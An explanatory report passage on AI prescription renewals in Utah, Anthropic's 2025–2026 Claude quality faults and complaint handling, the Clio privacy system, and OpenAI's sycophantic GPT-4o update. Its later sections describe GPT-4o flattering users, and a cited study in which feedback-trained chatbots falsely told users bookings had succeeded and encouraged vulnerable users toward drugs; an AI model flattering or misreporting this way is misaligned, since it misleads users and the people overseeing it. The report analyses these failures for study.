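Delaying a renewal also has a cost. If one in 50 escalated patients misses the appointment, and the resulting gap in treatment costs $1,000, each escalation costs another $20 on average. This doubles the threshold for the $5,000 mistake to 0.8%. Doctronic's argument for approving more renewals is therefore about avoiding gaps in treatment as well as saving its doctors' time.

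So far the doctor has caught every error. If the doctor catches only 80%, a review prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold becomes:

20 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.5%

If doctors miss some errors, the system should escalate slightly fewer cases, because each review prevents less harm. Some harm is also likely among the cases it does escalate. For example, a request with a 2% chance of error has an expected cost of $100 without review. Review by a perfect doctor lowers this to $20, the price of the review, while review by a doctor who misses one error in five lowers it to $40, because the missed errors add $20 in expected harm.

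All of this assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that its estimates of its own error risk match what happens. For example, about three in every 1,000 requests it rates at 0.3% should turn out to be mistakes. If it rates 700 requests at 0.3% when the real risk is 1.5%, it will approve them all, and the expected mistakes will cost $52,500. Sending all 700 to a doctor would have cost $14,000. The overconfidence that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in language models is therefore expensive here.

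A system's risk estimates can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. For example, 690 of those 700 patients might have a risk of 0.1%, while the other ten have a risk of 14% because of failing kidneys that the system hasn't detected. The average would be 0.3%, as the system estimated, but it would approve all ten, and at least one of them would probably get a drug they shouldn't have.

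Testing for such small risks takes many cases. If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, three times the threshold. They would need about 750 renewals without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.4%, assuming they notice every mistake. Phase one is too small. Phases one and two together might be large enough, but by then the system will have sent most of the prescriptions to pharmacies without a doctor's approval.

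### The risk in escalating less

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given that doctors had found 31% of escalations overly cautious. State officials, however, wrote in their data sheet that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Under the cost rule, 31% isn't high. A request exactly at the 0.4% threshold would turn out fine 249 times out of 250, so a well-adjusted system should produce many escalations that look unnecessary afterwards. Doctronic's doctors answered a somewhat different question, whether the system needed more information, but most of the cases they judged also ended well.

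Suppose the company loosens the threshold, and for every 1,000 requests the system now approves 60 of the 87 overly cautious cases. It also approves 15 of the 193 justified ones, because it can't separate the two groups perfectly. The company saves 75 reviews, worth $1,500. If each of those 15 renewals has more than a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a $5,000 mistake, the change costs more on average than it saves.

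The company would notice the saving long before the harm. A doctor who sees an escalated patient can report the same day that the escalation was unnecessary. A mistakenly approved renewal is discovered only if a doctor happens to review it or the patient falls ill. A patient with internal bleeding goes to an emergency department, where staff may never have heard of Doctronic, and the agreement requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of. If Doctronic adjusted its system using only the doctors' comments on escalations, it would receive almost all the complaints about excessive caution but learn of few missed problems.

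Sampling in phase three would help only a little. If the system approves 1,000 renewals in a month and five are wrong, a 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. Doctronic could review more of the renewals for risky drugs while keeping a random sample of the rest. Before loosening a threshold, it could also run the new version on past requests and have doctors examine every case that would no longer reach them. In the example, they would examine 75 cases and find the 15 that needed a doctor.

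### Whether doctors notice the mistakes

A doctor who checks an AI system's proposals all day may start to trust them too much, a tendency called automation bias. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and medical students, raised this concern in a June letter about the pilot.

Two experiments from 2025 support it. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. If Doctronic's reviewers caught one mistake in three, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%, and most of the mistakes they reviewed would still reach patients.

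*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases had an average diagnostic score of 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. No group worked without AI, so some of this difference may come from losing good advice rather than being misled by the errors.

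Both studies were small and used invented cases. Doctors might do better with real patients, or worse if they had to approve hundreds of nearly identical renewals with very few mistakes among them. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the proposals, so they weren't approving everything automatically. But a 91% agreement rate can come from a system that is usually right, from doctors who usually defer to it, or from both.

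Doctronic could test how well doctors catch unsafe renewals by having some of them decide before they see the system's proposal. It could also add invented requests with known problems to the doctors' queue, such as one for a patient who takes a blood thinner and has just started ibuprofen. If doctors stopped 80 of 100 such renewals, the company could use a catch rate of 80% in the cost rule.

### Objections from doctors

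Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't justify phases two and three. The state offered to review the pilot's data with the board, and the two have since formed a working group.

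The American College of Physicians concentrated on the later phases. It argued that agreement between the system and doctors doesn't by itself prove the system safe, and it opposes automatic renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe. It wants peer-reviewed tests on varied groups of patients that look for serious problems the system missed, and it wants companies to report near misses. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up. A patient who renews online every three months may miss a blood test or a cancer screening unrelated to the drug.

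Patients who can't get an appointment, however, may otherwise go without medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's system may help some of these people, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits when it reported on the first three months.

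### The dispute over health records

Critics also object that the system isn't required to check a patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a health record can also show that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist recently told her to stop taking the drug.

In its May memorandum, the state chose to require Doctronic to recommend that patients provide a health record or attend a free video appointment before a renewal, and to record the reason if a patient declined. It had also considered making one of these steps mandatory for every renewal, or changing nothing. Officials argued that many prescribers, including telehealth doctors and pharmacists who give emergency refills, already work without full records, and that a strict requirement would shut out people who have no regular doctor. The recorded reasons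 would show what keeps patients from sharing their records.

The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with other prescribers is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while the system has only a text conversation and a list of dispensed drugs. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where older test results matter most.

Two of the state's other arguments are weaker. Officials wrote that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and in the same memorandum they gave kidney tests for patients on metformin as an example of what a health record adds. They also relied on doctors reviewing every renewal in phase one. In phase two, that review comes only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, so a doctor who notices a missing test result may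 be too late to stop the patient taking the drug. In phase three, most renewals get no review.

Requiring records for some drugs and not others would be safer, and the state has taken steps toward this. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on three blood-thinning drugs would answer questions about bleeding, recent surgery and other medicines before each refill, and would be referred to a doctor if any answer was worrying. They would also need a doctor's visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salt balance, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

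Officials also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. Its later slides for the medical board list changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms, stronger requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

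## Claude's faults of August 2025: tracing user complaints to their causes

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's engineers couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and they opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports kept coming. They found three separate faults, which the company described on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

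The slow start was partly understandable. Willison points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

### Three faults in the servers

The models themselves had not changed. All three faults were in the software and settings that Anthropic used to run them.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when some short requests to Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers that Anthropic was preparing for the model's million-token context window. Those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent far more short requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

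On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to corrupt some answers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

A release at about the same time damaged the step in which a server picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the server chooses at random among the most likely ones. A large model runs on many chips, so the server has to gather the most likely tokens from all of them. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. With certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, the method returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability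 of 97%. If the server loses "Paris", it has to pick from the tokens that share the remaining 3%, and it may pick "Lyon".

Anthropic had found a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a deeper fault.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
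| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September, complete by 16 September except on Amazon's cloud |
| Out-of-place characters | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published | Reversed the change; added tests for unexpected characters |
| Likeliest token lost | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | Reversed the change; replaced the approximate method with an exact one |

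Anthropic might have stopped the corrupted characters sooner. In a notice that Willison quotes, the company said it had withdrawn a faulty release for Opus 4.1, which had degraded some answers for 56.5 hours up to 28 August. The dates match those of the corrupted characters, but these kept appearing in Sonnet 4's answers for five more days. If the same release caused them, checking every model that had received it could have revealed the problem in Sonnet 4 too.

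### Why the complaints contradicted each other

On 30 August, people using Sonnet 4 directly from Anthropic could encounter two of the faults and possibly all three. Haiku 3.5 users could encounter only the lost tokens. Opus 4.1 users had probably had poor responses for a few days, but that problem was over. Sonnet 4 users on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, had little to complain about because misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of requests. A reader of all the complaints would have found reports of odd characters, broken code and generally poor answers, with no single date, model or platform in common.

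Routing also gave users of the same model different experiences, because the software tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the server that had answered the first one. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If the software routed each request independently, about 330 people would get a bad answer, usually just one, and most would ignore it. If each misrouted person instead stayed on the wrong server for 20 requests, only 20 people would be affected, but each would get 20 bad answers. Those 20 would be sure the model was broken, while the other 980 would say it worked fine.

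About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try new versions by hand, and a small "canary" group gets them before everyone else. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If it writes one broken line during a long coding task, it may see the error message and fix the line. A benchmark that checks only the finished program then records a pass, even though a user would have had to wait for the fix.

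Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. On a benchmark of 500 questions with a pass rate of 70%, for example, chance alone typically moves the score by about two percentage points, whereas a fault that spoils 0.8% of the answers can lower it by at most 0.8 points.

Tests before a release can't catch a fault that starts afterwards. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which had seemed harmless.

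Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. An engineer could see someone complaining online about strange answers but could not read the answers themselves. A user who clicks thumbs-down shares the conversation with Anthropic, which may then keep it for years.

These limits protect users and are worth some delay, but they explain only part of the delay in this case. An engineer can find a misrouted request from its length and the type of server that answered it, without reading it. A program can also count Thai characters in replies to English questions without showing the text to anyone. Anthropic's bigger problem was that it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes.

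### A fault hidden in the average

Some companies train models on user ratings, but ratings can also help engineers find faults. Suppose 20% of ratings are normally thumbs-down, and then a fault affects 0.8% of requests and raises their thumbs-down rate to 80%. If users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers, 56,000 ratings would look like this.

| Server | Ratings | Thumbs-down | Rate |
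|---|---|---|---|
| Right type | 55,552 | 11,110 | 20% |
| Wrong type | 448 | 358 | 80% |
| All | 56,000 | 11,468 | 20.5% |

The overall rate rises by only 0.48 percentage points. To judge whether that could be chance, an engineer compares it with the standard error, the typical size of random variation. For two periods with *n* ratings each and thumbs-down rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the standard error of the difference is:

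√[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*]

A common rule is to take a difference seriously when it exceeds two standard errors. With rates of 20% and 20.48%, this requires about 56,000 ratings in each period. Even then, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time because of random variation. When the share of misrouted requests rises to 16%, as it did in the worst hour, the overall rate is 29.6% and 160 ratings in each period are enough.

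Splitting the ratings by server type makes the smaller fault obvious much sooner. About 1,250 ratings in total would include ten from the wrong servers. If eight of those ten are thumbs-down, chance is a very poor explanation, because a healthy server would produce a result that bad less than once in 10,000 tries.

This works only if the company links each rating to the request's model version, server type, software release, time and length. The shop's record of the kettle conversation lacks the server type, which only the model's developer knows, but the shop can send the developer the request ID.

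Engineers who split ratings in hundreds of ways will also find false patterns. With a threshold of two standard errors, about one healthy group in 40 will look unusually bad by chance. Using a stricter threshold, or checking again with the next day's ratings, removes most of these false patterns.

Ratings are also scarce. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) reports that programmers rated about 0.23% of an AI tool's diagnoses, nearly twice the median for Google's comparable tools. At that rate, 56,000 ratings would take 24 million answers. A shop with 2,000 chats a day would need 33 years to collect that many ratings, and about nine months to collect 1,250. A small company will learn more by reading each comment and opening the trace behind it.

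### From complaint to repair

A company can handle complaints in nine steps. The August faults show why each one is useful.

1. Collect the reports in one place, including those from support emails and social media. Attach the request ID and technical details where possible, and ask the user for them where not.
2. Remove duplicates, but keep count of them. Forty reports from one person may mean that the person is stuck on a bad server, while 40 reports from 40 people suggest a wider fault.
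3. Group the reports by symptom, then look for technical details they share. Symptom and cause need separate labels, because a garbled answer can come from a faulty server or from a customer's own settings. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts user-reported failures of open models in this way. Between versions of Meta's Llama models, the share of failures due to users' configuration or usage fell from 27.1% to 11.8%, so last year's usual cause may be a poor guess today.
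4. Rate the severity by the possible harm, the number of people exposed and whether the fault is still happening. One dangerous answer about a medicine should come before 500 complaints about formatting.
5. Reproduce the fault under the original conditions. Rerunning the prompt on a healthy server proves little. The lost-token fault was especially awkward because it could come and go when engineers switched their debugging tools on.
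6. Assign the case to the team that controls the suspected part, with one named person responsible for it.
7. Fix the fault, starting with a reversal of the latest change if that is safe. Anthropic never reproduced the lost-token fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway as a precaution.
8. Add a test that fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one. A test that passes on both would let the fault return.
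9. Tell the people who reported it what happened, and give them an update earlier if the repair takes long. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident page, the company named affected models and dates on 9 September, eight days before its full explanation.

If a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, the company should withdraw the latest release without waiting to finish sorting the complaints.

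### New faults in spring 2026

After the August faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, the first two of which overlapped.

| Change to Claude Code | Dates | Result |
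|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March–7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16–20 April | Coding got worse; one evaluation showed a 3% drop |

These problems were in Claude Code and related products, and Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers behind those products were working properly. The checks it had promised may have helped it do so. But much of the earlier pattern returned. Each change reached different users at different times, the complaints again looked like normal variation at first, and neither the company's evaluations nor its own staff's use initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic said the repairs were possible because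 users had sent reports through the /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to see. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and release riskier changes gradually. These promises address the new faults better than the 2025 promises did, but both sets are specific to the failures that came just before them.

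Anthropic also lost some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that people felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints and that several said they had cancelled subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problems, and argued that developers need information during an incident. The word "silence" is a little unfair for the first change, which Anthropic had announced inside the product. But for the deletion bug, even a short notice that engineers were investigating forgetfulness would have saved programmers from searching their own code for the cause.

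### Clio: finding patterns without reading chats

Most people who get a bad answer never report it. A company's staff could read a sample of the unreported conversations, but users would lose privacy and the staff would see only a tiny fraction. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, which uses Claude to describe patterns across large numbers of conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

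A small model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details. "I'm Ana Ruiz from Leeds and my dishwasher won't drain" might become "The user asked how to repair a dishwasher." Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Clio then sorts the summaries into clusters with a method called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps. For example, suppose each summary is a single number instead of 768, the summaries are at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The first cluster contains only 1, and the second contains 2, 9 and 10, which average 7. With the centres now at 1 and 7, the 2 moves to the first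 cluster. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, with two summaries in each cluster.

Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. A larger model names and describes the remaining groups from samples of their summaries, again leaving out private details, and a final automated check removes any description that still contains them. Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories. In 2024 the whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

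Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it was right 84% of the time. Staff also checked summaries of real conversations by hand, which are messier than invented ones, and found 96% of the summaries accurate. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated grader found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

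Clio has helped Anthropic find networks of accounts that produced spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can then trace results to accounts.

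Engineers could in principle use Clio to look for faults like those of August 2025. They could have it check whether the user complained about an answer, then compare the results by week and server type. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a fault that affected 0.8% would appear in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't mention using Clio in either postmortem. For this purpose, Clio's weaknesses are that it can't reliably find rare events and that its accuracy figures are for topics, not for judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

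Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none. Clio's descriptions of groups also tend to overstate harm, and two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic advises researchers to count problems with fixed categories and use Clio's groups to understand what those categories contain.

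Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half the conversations. The researchers saw only group descriptions and totals, which made errors hard to catch. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the Claude conversations.

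An outside team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the system with invented medical chats and found that its protections could fail to keep a person's medical history private. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring better filtering and tighter access, but considers such an attack too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the outside audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that only formal guarantees would be enough.

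*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with such a guarantee, called differential privacy. The system adds controlled randomness so that no single conversation can noticeably affect the published results. In the simplest version, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) later applied the method to real requests for AI-generated images. But the randomness makes small groups harder to see, so a company that wants to find a fault affecting a few dozen people will still need those people to report it.

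## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs-up ratings

User ratings can mislead a company as well as help it find faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Users who tried it before the release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

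### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

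Some of the flattery was silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also admitted to more serious effects, including that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

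The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### How a click becomes a reward

Once a model can predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to prompts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

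OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the April update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody has rated the answers a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate them. In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't explain its own method in this detail.

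OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. A small example with invented numbers shows how both can be true.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to open the cereal café. An honest answer explains the risks, and a flattering one calls the idea brilliant. The main signal scores the quality of each answer, and a second signal predicts the user's approval. The software adds them up, with a weight *w* on approval:

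total = quality + *w* × approval

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total, *w* = 0 | Total, *w* = 0.3 | Total, *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

The honest answer scores well above the flattering one when approval has no weight, and it still scores higher when the weight is 0.3. Suppose two separate changes to the training each add 0.3 to the weight. An engineer who tests them one at a time finds that the honest answer scores higher both times. Together they raise the weight to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher, although nobody has changed the main signal. The ranking changes at a weight of 0.5, where the flattering answer's lead of 0.4 in approval exactly offsets its deficit of 0.2 in quality. Above that weight, each round of training on similar questions makes flattery more likely,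 so even a small lead in score can change the model's behaviour a lot.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classes the episode as reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in a way its designers didn't intend. It also notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". A written instruction like this has limited effect if training rewards sycophancy.

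The ratings' share of the blame is less certain. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It did not describe testing a version trained in the same way but without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

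### Good figures and uneasy testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared test sets, covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users and how it answered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Neither kind of evaluation was likely to catch a model that praised a bad business plan.

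Engineers had narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, a step that OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH seemed slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but an audit trail of the release decision would settle the matter.

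OpenAI chose to rely on favourable figures from users over a few people's impressions. It had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against those figures. The figures also mattered commercially, because the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of the product's success.

However, they were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings. A good result could show that the training had worked without showing that the answers were better. Individual users also could not easily notice the problem, since someone whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell whether it says the same to everyone else. The flattery was much easier to see once everyone had the same version and could compare answers.

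### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised many changes, some of which are visible in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The relevant cards are the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 update of ChatGPT's default models, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Promise in spring 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
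| Test for sycophancy before a release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Block a release for bad behaviour, even if A/B tests look good | OpenAI described blocking alignment tests in September 2026, but for AI agents that might overstep their permissions |
| Test more kinds of behaviour | OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025 |
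| Explain smaller updates and their weaknesses | The August 2026 card shows where the new default models did worse |
| Let users choose a personality | Users could do so by autumn 2025 |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Unclear |
| Give much more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear |

The clearest change came with GPT-5. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a prepared set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If OpenAI graded the test answers the same way as the training answers, some of the improvement may reflect quirks of that grading. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a claim of further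 progress on sycophancy in a later default model.

OpenAI again faced conflicting test results with its August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the model's answers broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that online trials had shown no increase in undesirable answers. This is better evidence than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the company counted bad answers as well as approval. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small trial could miss a real increase. The model's card reports a test for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't use it to check whether flattery has returned.

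OpenAI still has a commercial reason to make ChatGPT agreeable. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley's message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### An early warning from simulated users

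Researchers had described the danger before the update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from users simulated by other LLMs. In one scenario, a user asked a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot told users that their booking had succeeded.

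In another scenario, people told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs. The researchers made 2% of them reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give the others sensible advice. It could tell them apart by their background descriptions, which presented some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

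A company would struggle to notice this in its averages, because 98% of users would get good advice and the other 2% would give high ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's test scores. When the researchers had another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data in the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

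Williams and colleagues showed that a very small number of users who reward harmful behavior could be enough for a model to learn it. They designed their simulated users to reward such behavior, so the results don't show how many real people would.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta has tried similar training on real users. In the Meta AI chatbot, people can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. They used it to train three versions of a chat model. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in training, but the weight on predicted hearts varied. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts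 for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The training clearly produced more hearts at the higher weight. The 9.7% rise at the lower weight is much less certain, with a margin of error that runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

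People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. As a side effect, the models trained on hearts tended to end conversations without making them any better, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a user who was typing gibberish.

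The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people tend to dislike being refused. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety signal to compensate.

### Why people like bad advice

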